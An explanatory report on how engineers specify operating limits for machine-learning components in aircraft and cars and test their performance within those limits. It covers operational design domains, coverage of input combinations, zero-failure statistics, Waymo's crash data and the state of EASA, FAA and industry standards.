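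Accuracy can also fall steeply when conditions change in kind rather than degree, as when a truck classifier trained on vans and lorries is shown a tanker. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), accuracy on such unseen subtypes fell by 29 to 40 points on three data sets and by 7 to 13 on a fourth. The classifiers' confidence scores fell by only 2 to 16 points, so they gave little warning of the drop. *OODBench* (2026) reports that a vision-language model was right on 85 percent of ordinary cases but only 40 percent of the hardest shifted ones, where guessing would have scored 50.

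### Smooth averages and jagged single cases

The same classifier can fit Lohn's curves and still flip its answer after a tiny change to a photograph, although the two findings seem to conflict. Suppose testers take 1,000 photographs of trucks and add computer-generated fog at four increasing levels.

| Fog level | Accuracy | Photographs wrong | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 20 | – | – |
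| 1 | 96% | 40 | 28 | 8 |
| 2 | 94% | 60 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 92% | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 90% | 100 | 45 | 25 |

Accuracy falls by exactly two points at each fog level. But the classifier's answer changes between right and wrong for 36 photographs from level 0 to level 1, and for 70 from level 3 to level 4. The classifier gets some photographs wrong in light fog but right in thicker fog. For example, it might get a photograph right at levels 0, 2 and 3 and wrong at levels 1 and 4.

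Each photograph counts for only a thousandth of the average. If the results for *k* of the *n* photographs change between two fog levels, accuracy can change by at most *k*/*n*, and by less if some changes cancel out. The average therefore changes smoothly as long as the results for different photographs change at different fog densities. If many changed together, perhaps because the camera switched to infrared at a certain density, the average would drop suddenly too.

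Interpolating between test points therefore works for average accuracy in this example. A tester who measured 96 percent at level 1 and 94 percent at level 2 could reasonably expect about 95 percent halfway between. But the tester could not tell whether the classifier would be right about a particular truck at that halfway point, even if it was right at both levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure the stability of individual answers separately, by altering a photograph slightly over about 30 frames and counting how often the answer changes from one frame to the next. They found that networks could rank differently on this test than on the test of average accuracy under damage.

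Average performance is enough to guide a decision when errors add up and no single error does much harm. Suppose a freight yard uses the classifier to count trucks in 10,000 photographs a day, 8,000 in clear air and 2,000 in the thickest fog. The yard can expect 160 errors in clear air and 200 in fog. If a clerk takes one minute to correct each error, that is six hours of work a day, and the manager can decide whether the classifier is worth using in fog. Lohn proposes that certifiers do something similar by setting an acceptable failure rate for each degree of departure from the training data and estimating how often each degree of departure will occur.

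The manager's calculation holds only while the mix of photographs stays the same. If a new customer sends mostly tankers, the yard needs a separate figure for tankers. Likewise, a hospital choosing between two classifiers needs results for each group of its patients as well as overall results.

Average error rates are not enough to justify an emergency brake that relies on the classifier alone, because a single missed truck can kill someone. Banning the classifier's use above fog level 2 would cut the highest error rate from 10 to 6 percent, but it would still miss 2 percent of trucks in clear air, and nobody could predict which ones. To let the classifier brake unaided, engineers would need evidence about individual inputs, such as a proof that covers every image in a region. Otherwise, the car would need another sensor that can detect the trucks the classifier misses.

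## Writing down the operating limits of a learned component

An average error rate is useful only with a statement of the conditions it applies to. For a learned component, engineers usually state these as an operational design domain (ODD), a list of the operating conditions, with their ranges, in which the component should work. The term comes from the car industry. Aviation engineers have adapted it so that they can divide an aircraft's envelope among its systems and give one part to a learned component.

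### From the aircraft's envelope to the model's

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this process with an invented envelope. The aircraft's envelope is a region on a graph of altitude against Mach number. Engineers assign the take-off part of it to a machine-learning constituent, which is a trained model and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. They then decide how much of that part the model itself should handle.

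| Region | Mach number | Altitude (feet) | Reason for its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified for the constituent | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 | Take-off only |
| Assigned to the model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 | Too little data on take-offs below sea level |
| Met in operation | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 | Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off |

The aircraft may still take off from an airport below sea level, so the ordinary software must recognise this and use another method instead of the model. Engineers can plan for that gap because they chose it. The designers may have meant to exclude cargo aircraft too, but if they overlooked a requirement, they will discover the mistake in operation.

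Some combinations of values within the ranges cannot occur, so the regions are not complete rectangles. For example, an aircraft could be at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet only on a runway at that altitude, and no runway is that high.

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters of an ODD into three groups. Environmental parameters include air temperature and wind, or brightness and blur for a camera. Operational parameters include altitude, speed and the aircraft's angles. System health covers whether the component must still work after a sensor fails or a part deteriorates. The stiffness of the Electra's engine mounting would belong to system health, so designers who work through all three groups are more likely to think of such a condition.

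### The parameter nobody listed

Once engineers have defined a region, they can sort the data a model may receive. The examples in this table refer to the region assigned to the take-off model.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the region, with correct values | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with one parameter at its extreme | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
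| Corner case | Several parameters at their extremes at once | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Outlier | Outside the region | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | Inside the region only because of a data error | The same point, with its altitude wrongly scaled to 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside every listed range, but belongs outside because of an unlisted parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

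A point's category depends on whether it is judged against the model's region or the constituent's. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a corner case for the constituent, which must handle it.

Novelty is the hardest category to handle. In the invented example, the designers listed only altitude and Mach number, and they collected all their data at similar air temperatures. The speed of sound rises with temperature, so an aircraft flying at a given speed has a lower Mach number in warm air. The same altitude and Mach number can therefore describe a different physical situation on a hot day, and the model's response may be wrong for it. In the example, the model gives the response at Mach 0.3 that would be correct at Mach 0.225.

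These figures exaggerate the effect. At 14,000 feet, air 30 °C warmer than standard would lower the Mach number by about 5 percent at a fixed speed. A drop from 0.3 to 0.225 would require air at about 190 °C. Still, a monitor that checks only altitude and Mach number would accept the input, as the example shows.

Kaakai and colleagues point out that novelty may be impossible to detect in operation, because engineers who knew how to detect it would have listed the parameter. Sometimes engineers can detect its effect, for example when the model's output leaves its permitted range. The problem may also be less severe for a camera component, since an unlisted condition such as smoke changes the pixels the component receives, whereas temperature in the take-off example is not among the model's inputs.

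The written limits should have excluded the warm-air reading. Outliers can reveal the opposite mistake, as with the cargo aircraft's higher speeds, which the limits should have included. Engineers find both kinds of mistake by testing, reviewing the ODD or studying service records, and then change a range or add a parameter.

The envelope of a physical system can also lack a parameter, as the Electra's did, but the omission is harder to find in a learned component because nobody wrote down how the output should depend on each condition. An engineer who derives a formula for lift has to include air density, but a model trained without temperature readings can still fit data from one climate very well. Testing it on data from the same climate will not reveal the omission.

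### An estimator of helicopter weight

Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor. Operators add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload, which gives a deliberately high estimate. A more accurate estimate would help with terrain warnings and with deciding when to replace mechanical parts. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the weight from sensor readings during take-off. The team comes from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre.

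The network receives 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. Each estimate therefore depends on 350 numbers. The written limits have two parts:

- Each parameter has a lowest and a highest permitted value, which apply at all 25 moments. Speed, for example, might run from 0 to 90 metres per second and altitude from 0 to 6,000 metres.
- Additional rules exclude areas where the data are too thin or the network performs badly. A rule might reject any input in which one parameter is below a certain value while another is above a certain value.

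With each estimate, the component reports whether the input was within these limits, so software can check the envelope. Engineers who write an exclusion rule after seeing where the network fails need new test data, because the rule will improve the score on the old data even if the failures happened by chance.

Performance within the limits is harder to specify. Valot and colleagues say that no obvious formula links the 14 parameters to the weight, so they cannot state in advance the correct output for every input. Someone could still check the estimate for a particular helicopter by weighing it.

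They therefore set requirements for the network's errors as a whole. The mean error must be below 3 percent of the maximum take-off weight, and on the test data it was 1.9 percent. The estimates must also account for more than 80 percent of the variation in the true weights, and they accounted for 84.9 percent.

Another requirement covers take-offs outside the test set. With at least 99 percent probability, the mean error over all data in the ODD must be within 5 percent of the mean error on the test set. A test result of exactly 3 percent could therefore correspond to a true mean of up to 3.15 percent. Valot and colleagues repeatedly resampled their 2,110 test cases and found an upper bound of about 2 percent.

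The 99 percent applies to the mean error and not to any single estimate. For example, a mean of 1.9 percent could result from errors of 1.5 percent on 95 take-offs in 100 and 9.5 percent on the other five. If the helicopter's maximum take-off weight is 10,000 kilograms, the estimate would be wrong by 950 kilograms on one take-off in 20. The figure also depends on the mix of test cases. Resampling those cases cannot show what happens in a kind of take-off they don't include.

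This specification therefore differs from the strength rule for a wing, which applies at every point. A separate stability requirement does apply at every point, but it limits only how much the estimate changes when every input changes by the smallest step the computer can represent. That protects against rounding errors, but not much against a sensor that reads 1 percent too high.

### A box of ranges contains untested combinations

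The weight estimator's range limits also allow inputs that no helicopter could produce. For example, the speed input could alternate between 0 and 90 metres per second every half second, and every reading would still be in range. Exclusion rules can remove some of these inputs, but only those that someone has thought of. The design therefore includes a second learned model to flag inputs unlike the training data. The draft aviation standard that the team follows does not yet cover the kind of learning this second model uses.

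Even combinations that could occur may have no data. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, measured this for VerticalCAS, software that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They divided the range of each input into bins:

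| Input | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| One's own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| The other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | Nine possible values | 9 |

Multiplying the numbers of bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft flies level and ignored the previous advice, which left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations. Their existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but these fell into only 6,455 of the combinations (3.36 percent), with an average of about 305 rows in each.

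The team then removed combinations that it considered harmless. The aircraft's vertical speed is at most 3,200 feet per minute, and a near collision requires a height difference of less than 100 feet. With *t* seconds left, only aircraft whose heights differ by no more than

100 + 3,200*t*/60 feet

can still come that close. With six seconds left, the limit is 420 feet. Beyond about 26 seconds, the whole range of 1,500 feet matters.

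Stefani and colleagues also excluded encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. These two steps reduced the number of combinations to 76,416, of which the data covered 2,001, or 2.62 percent. The low coverage is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations to cover every combination. A program can now list the combinations that lack data, and engineers can simulate them one by one.

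The researchers say that their method discards no safety-relevant combination. The claim is convincing for the height limit, which follows from how fast the aircraft can climb or descend. It is less convincing for aircraft that are moving apart, because bad advice from the component could make them converge. The method also assumes that the other aircraft flies level, which leaves out many real encounters, so covering all 76,416 combinations would still not cover the whole five-input table.

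A combination counts as covered once one simulation falls in it, whether or not the component gave good advice. Stefani and colleagues accept that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for safety. Without a bound on how fast the component's behaviour changes, one good result doesn't show that it behaves well in the rest of the bin.

Engineers also have to choose whether to cover every combination or concentrate on the likely ones. Equal coverage puts effort into encounters that may never happen, but testing only common encounters can miss the rare ones for which people want a collision-avoidance system. Stefani and colleagues would let engineers drop very unlikely combinations if the certifying authority agrees.

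The method takes much more work as the number of inputs grows. Ten bins for each of the weight estimator's 14 parameters would give 100 trillion combinations, even if each parameter stayed constant throughout the take-off. If the 350 readings could vary separately, two bins for each would give about 10¹⁰⁵ combinations. Engineers can combine related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain, but then they have to check that they have not merged conditions in which the component behaves differently.

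### Training data rarely surround a new input

Another way to set limits is to accept only inputs that lie among the training examples. With one parameter, this means any value between the smallest and largest in the training data. With more parameters, the equivalent region is the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the training examples. The hull excludes some of the untested corners of a box of ranges, but with many parameters it also excludes almost all other inputs.

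Suppose an input consists of *d* independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

1. A new input typically lies at a distance of about √d from the centre.
2. Measure how far each training example extends in the direction of the new input. These distances follow the same normal distribution, however large *d* is.
3. Among *n* examples, the largest of these distances is roughly √(2 ln n).
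4. If √d is larger, the new input lies beyond every training example in that direction, so no weighted average of them can reach it.

When an input has two numbers, such as altitude and Mach number, a typical new input lies about √d = 1.4 from the center of the data. A training set of 1,000 examples extends to about √(2 ln n) = 3.7, so a new input usually has training examples around it. When an input has 350 numbers, a typical new input lies about 18.7 from the center, while even a million examples extend only to about 5.3. Extending to 18.7 would take roughly 10⁷⁶ examples.

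Real readings are correlated. A helicopter's altitude hardly changes in half a second, so its 350 readings contain much less variety than 350 independent numbers. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated too. Such correlation reduces the effective number of dimensions, but often not enough for the training examples to surround most new inputs.

Interpolation between test points thus has a clear geometric meaning for a physical envelope with a few variables, and much less for a component with hundreds or thousands of inputs. However, a component can still handle an input outside the hull correctly. The image classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested still labelled most new photographs correctly. A rule that accepted only inputs inside the hull would reject nearly all useful inputs, so engineers have to describe the limits in some other way.

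### Limits in weather, inputs in pixels

Operators need limits on things they can observe, such as fog, distance and time of day, but a camera component receives only pixels. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried to connect such limits to pixels for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They began with six ranges for the aircraft's position and orientation.

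| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point, measured along the ground | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8 to −2.2 degrees |
| Sideways path angle | −4 to 4 degrees |
| Yaw (direction of the nose relative to the runway) | −10 to 10 degrees |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8 to 0 degrees |
| Roll (bank to one side) | −10 to 10 degrees |

They then added restrictions as they found out what the component and its data could support:

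- The runway must have the usual pattern of stripes near its start.
- The aircraft must be in position to land on only one runway, because the network could not otherwise tell which of two parallel runways the pilot intended to use.
- The whole runway must be visible in the image.
- The landing must take place in clear daylight.

The daylight restriction arose because Cappi and colleagues produced most of their images with Google Earth Studio, which could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes. They used synthetic images because labelling enough real photographs would have cost too much. They later added images from Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can render both, and considered the restriction obsolete. But they left for future work whether synthetic images resemble real ones closely enough.

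Restrictions can also conflict with the ranges. The aiming point is 300 metres past the start of the runway, so an aircraft 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) short of the aiming point has already passed the start, and a forward-facing camera cannot see the whole runway. Together, these limits require a minimum distance of more than 300 metres, not the 148 metres in the table.

Geometry is the easier part to translate into pixels. An object of width *w* at distance *D* appears about *fw*/*D* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If *f* is 2,000, a runway 45 metres wide appears about 16 pixels wide at three nautical miles and 300 pixels wide at 300 metres. Engineers can similarly use the permitted angles to calculate where the runway can appear in the image, then check whether the training images cover those sizes and positions. Cappi and colleagues found only a few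 images in which the runway looked very large, which could be a weakness just before landing.

Weather has no such formula. They suggest translating it into image properties such as brightness and contrast, and justifying the translation. Mist lowers contrast, but so do dusk and a dirty lens. The networks in Lohn's tests reacted differently to different kinds of damage, so good performance in one low-contrast scene is limited evidence of good performance in another. Software can easily check a limit on contrast and a pilot can easily understand "no mist", but neither limit can reliably replace the other.

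The real landing videos also differed from the training images in where the runway appeared. It tended to be towards the lower right, apparently because of where people had placed their cameras in the cockpit. The six ranges describe where the aircraft is but not where the camera sits inside it, so camera position could easily become an unlisted parameter if an operator mounted the camera differently.

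Cappi and colleagues also propose describing the contents of an image. To recognise a runway, people need some features, such as its four-sided shape and main markings. Other features, such as a control tower or tyre marks, help but are not always present. The colour of nearby vegetation should make no difference. If an analysis shows that the network relies on vegetation, its developers need to change the training data or retrain it.

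Such a list uses terms an operator can understand, but it describes how people recognise runways, not necessarily how the network does. The list also depends on distance, because from several kilometres away the markings may be invisible and a stretch of motorway can have much the same shape as a runway.

### Runways and roads

Automotive engineers used operational design domains (ODDs) before aviation did. As Cappi and colleagues explain, SAE International, an engineering standards body, defined the term for automated driving. Its definition covers the environment, location and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ISO 34503, a newer standard, separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is everything the vehicle may actually meet. Nobody can specify the target domain completely. The designers should bring the ODD as close to it as they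 can and must ensure the system switches off outside the ODD.

The standard also divides the surroundings into scenery, which stays in place, and dynamic elements, which move. This division explains much of the difference between landing on a runway and driving on a road. Runway markings follow international standards, pilots approach from a narrow range of directions, and the network has to find only one object, so six ranges can describe a large part of the task. On a road, pedestrians and other drivers react to the vehicle and to each other, and no range of positions can describe what they will do next.

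Engineers of automated road vehicles usually build an operational design domain (ODD) from scenarios, such as a car pulling out at a junction. Kaakai and colleagues instead start from parameters and the data available for them. The two approaches overlap, because Cappi and colleagues also recommend scenarios for difficult landings, such as a crosswind approach with the nose turned into the wind.

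If the conditions in the target domain are impossible to list, designers cannot prove that an ODD includes every condition that matters. They can keep comparing the ODD with experience, but a vehicle can switch off outside the ODD's limits only if something detects that it has left them.

### What authorities require

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning asks applicants to define an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learning constituent. EASA considers a correct and complete ODD necessary for good training and test data. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA also expects the test data to cover the whole ODD, but neither its guidance nor any standard gives a method for showing this. Another DLR study, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), also reports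 that developers receive no further guidance on how to define these domains.

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA says it is neither a definitive nor a detailed way to show compliance. EASA is developing formal rules. It published a proposal for detailed specifications on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA describes the aim as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

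EASA wrote the 2025 proposal in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give users instructions that include the system's accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. This is close to a legal duty to state an envelope, although the Act does not require the provider to show acceptable performance at every point inside it. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). EASA's own rules are to put the requirements into practice for aviation.

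Industry is writing a more detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, is developing it with SAE International. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In October 2026, the web page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

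In the US, the FAA works application by application and agrees with each applicant on what evidence will be enough, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. In an early case, Collins Aerospace described the ODD, training data and test results for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA also expects data to cover the whole domain of valid inputs. It is concerned that ED-324 focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one.

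Both authorities are starting with less critical functions. Aviation assigns each item an assurance level based on how serious its failure would be, with A the most demanding. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no learned components at level A or B, and that the first edition of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D. Valot and colleagues assume level C for their weight estimator, so it could fit within these limits. A runway detector that a landing depended on would probably need a higher level, and industry and regulators have not yet agreed on guidance for anything above C.

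## Measuring performance inside the stated limits

After engineers specify a component's ODD, testers have to measure how well the component works within it. They can choose test conditions deliberately and calculate performance between them, as aircraft testers mostly do. They can also draw test cases at random from the mix of conditions the component will operate in. Random sampling doesn't require a theory of how performance varies between test points, but it supports only claims about average performance.

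### Fitting a surface to a few tests

Testers usually use design of experiments to choose test conditions. Suppose they want to know how often a truck classifier is right in different fog densities, at distances from 50 to 150 metres. They could test it in the thinnest and thickest fog, at the shortest and longest distances, with 500 new photographs for each of the four combinations.

| | 50 metres | 150 metres |
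|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 98% | 94% |
| Thick fog | 92% | 84% |

Next they fit a response surface, a formula that gives the expected result for any combination of conditions. If x₁ runs from −1 in light fog to 1 in thick fog, and x₂ runs from −1 at 50 metres to 1 at 150 metres, the formula is

accuracy = 92 − 4x₁ − 3x₂ − x₁x₂

The last term is an interaction between fog and distance, included because fog reduces accuracy more at long distances than at short ones. Testers can use the equation to interpolate between the conditions they tested. For example, in medium fog at 100 metres, x₁ and x₂ are both zero, so the predicted accuracy is 92 percent.

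Finally, they calculate how much the prediction could vary with the choice of 500 photographs at each point. For the prediction of 92 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.2 points either way. They can also check the formula by running a test in the middle. A result of 91 percent would support the formula, while 80 percent would show that the surface is curved and that they need more test points.

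The margin of 1.2 points is valid only if the formula has the right shape. Suppose the camera changes its exposure setting at a certain fog density, and accuracy drops to 60 percent over a narrow range. The four corner tests would give the same surface and margin, and the check in the middle would reveal the drop only if it fell in that range.

The Department of Defense warns about this overestimate of predictability. It can be severe, because many trained networks always give the same output for exactly the same input. A tester who repeats an identical input will measure no variation, even if a slightly different input would give a very different output.

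The Department recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and possibly by different methods. Design of experiments may be adequate for the average, but the worst case needs adversarial search, in which each result is used to choose the next test. For example, a surface fitted to the results of a designed experiment could help the freight yard's manager estimate a clerk's workload, but not identify which trucks an emergency brake would miss.

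### What a small test programme has to assume

Testers could instead try every combination of conditions on a fine grid, but this can take far too long. With ten levels per parameter, the helicopter weight estimator has 100 trillion combinations, which would take about three million years to test at one simulated take-off per second. Design-of-experiments methods need far fewer tests, but each method relies on assumptions about how the component behaves.

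| Programme for 14 parameters | Tests | What testers must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of ten levels | 10¹⁴ | Nothing unexpected happens between neighbouring levels |
| Every combination of two levels | 16,384 | Performance follows straight lines between the two levels of each parameter |
| A surface with curves and paired interactions | At least 120 | The curves are simple and parameters interact only in pairs |
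| Every pair of ten levels at least once | At least 100 | No failure depends on three or more parameters together |
| The separate effect of each parameter | 16 | Performance follows straight lines and parameters do not interact |

An aerodynamicist can often say which of a wing's parameters interact and which have nearly linear effects, so a small test programme may be enough. Usually no one knows this about a trained network.

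### Zero failures in *n* trials

With random sampling, the number of tests needed to estimate average accuracy does not depend on how many inputs a component has. If a component is right on 98 percent of 2,000 randomly chosen cases, its true average accuracy is probably within about 0.6 percentage points of that, whether it has 14 inputs or three million.

Rare failures are harder to measure. Suppose a component fails on any one trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is

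(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers who have seen no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record became unlikely. If they treat anything below 5 percent as unlikely, the limit is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. The 95 percent describes the test procedure, meaning that if the true rate were above 1 percent, at least 95 in 100 such test series would include a failure. This upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, and for 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

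A failure raises the number of trials needed. With one failure, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. Strictly speaking, developers who retrain the component to correct the fault must start counting trials again from zero.

### One failure in a billion hours

By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a component meets aviation's strictest limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

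Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, made a similar calculation for ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than a one-in-a-billion chance per hour. At that rate, one unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

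They also examined three ways to shorten the test:

- Testers can run the software faster than real time. This helps if the system rarely receives an input. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second or more, so a test that takes a tenth of a second per input saves no time.
- Programmers can find and fix faults, then extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend it would need 23 fixes, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.
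- Designers can run several separately written versions and let them vote. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Testing cannot easily confirm that versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. Testers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate of about 3 in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

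These figures apply to any system tested as a sealed box, whether or not it has learned components. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically claim for software is "relatively modest". Aircraft manufacturers can support claims of one failure in a billion hours because, as well as sampling, they can calculate how a structure carries its loads and combine the measured failure rates of physically separate parts.

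### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Road deaths are rare enough to cause the same difficulty. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate was no higher. The 3/*n* rule gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

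Even a car as safe as a human driver would probably have some fatal crashes over that distance. The same method gives how many miles are needed after each death.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Estimating the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20 percent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles could be enough to show that the injury rate is below a limit.

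Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles to prove their cars safe before releasing them. The largest record since then has come from cars already in service.

### What driverless miles had shown by late 2026

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. In late October this was still the latest published total, and it was growing by about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Alphabet's chief executive put the figure above 300 million, according to a one-line news item, 新浪汽车's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026).

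These totals are close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but they do not establish how Waymo compares on deaths. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that the company has not yet driven enough to separate out fatal crashes. Without a count of deaths, nobody can tell which row of the table applies. The benchmarks also differ, because the figure of 1.09 covers all motor vehicles on all American roads, including motorcycles and motorways, whereas Waymo's comparison covers surface streets.

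The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 percent. That implies about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark. For three crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the crash rate is about 0.029 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

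The result depends on whether the comparison is fair. Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police reports and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive. For crashes with any injury, it also corrects for the estimated 32 percent that drivers do not report. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

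Empty cars could also make the injury figures look better, because they have nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). This cannot explain the whole difference, however, because injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93 percent below the benchmark.

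A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, offers some outside confirmation. It examined 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, Clubic reports. In Austin, however, the cars' overall crash rate was 4 percent higher. The institute's president has also warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae.

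The overall reduction averages over large differences between conditions. Injury crashes were 90 percent below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65 percent below it in Los Angeles. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Someone planning to use the cars in a new city would not know which of these figures to expect.

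The mileage data therefore support a claim about average injury rates on particular streets, but provide little evidence about any single situation. Waymo describes the data as a retrospective check and uses separate methods to decide whether its cars are ready.

### When test conditions differ from use

The 3/*n* rule and the margins for average accuracy both assume that test cases come from the same mix as the cases in use. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of photographs taken by day and 10 percent of those taken at night. If 5 percent of the test photographs were taken at night, the measured error rate is 1.45 percent. A customer who takes half of their photographs at night will see an error rate of 5.5 percent. Testing more photographs from the original mix would make the 1.45 percent estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to that customer's error rate.

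Testers can correct for a known difference by measuring day and night separately and weighting the results by the customer's proportions, but they need enough cases in each group. A random test set of 2,000 photographs with 5 percent taken at night contains only about 100 night scenes. Even if the classifier got all of them right, its error rate at night could still be 3 percent.

Controlled tests can differ from real use in ways nobody has measured. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that much early military testing happens in controlled environments that may miss the complications of real operations. Waymo's miles come from real streets, but all five cities have mild winters. According to El Español, the company plans to reach Toronto in 2028. The 271 million miles driven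 in those five cities are weak evidence about driving in a Toronto snowstorm.

Trials must also be independent. A camera that records 25 frames a second takes 250 pictures of a truck in ten seconds, but a classifier that misses the truck in one frame may well miss it in most of the others. Counting these as 250 trials would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The component should also stay the same throughout the test. If a company updates its driving software every few months, the total mileage covers several versions, and only some of those miles were driven with the version now on the road. The Department of Defense expects the timing and size of errors in learned systems to be unpredictable, and advises testers to keep a system's full reliability history instead of a single average time between failures.

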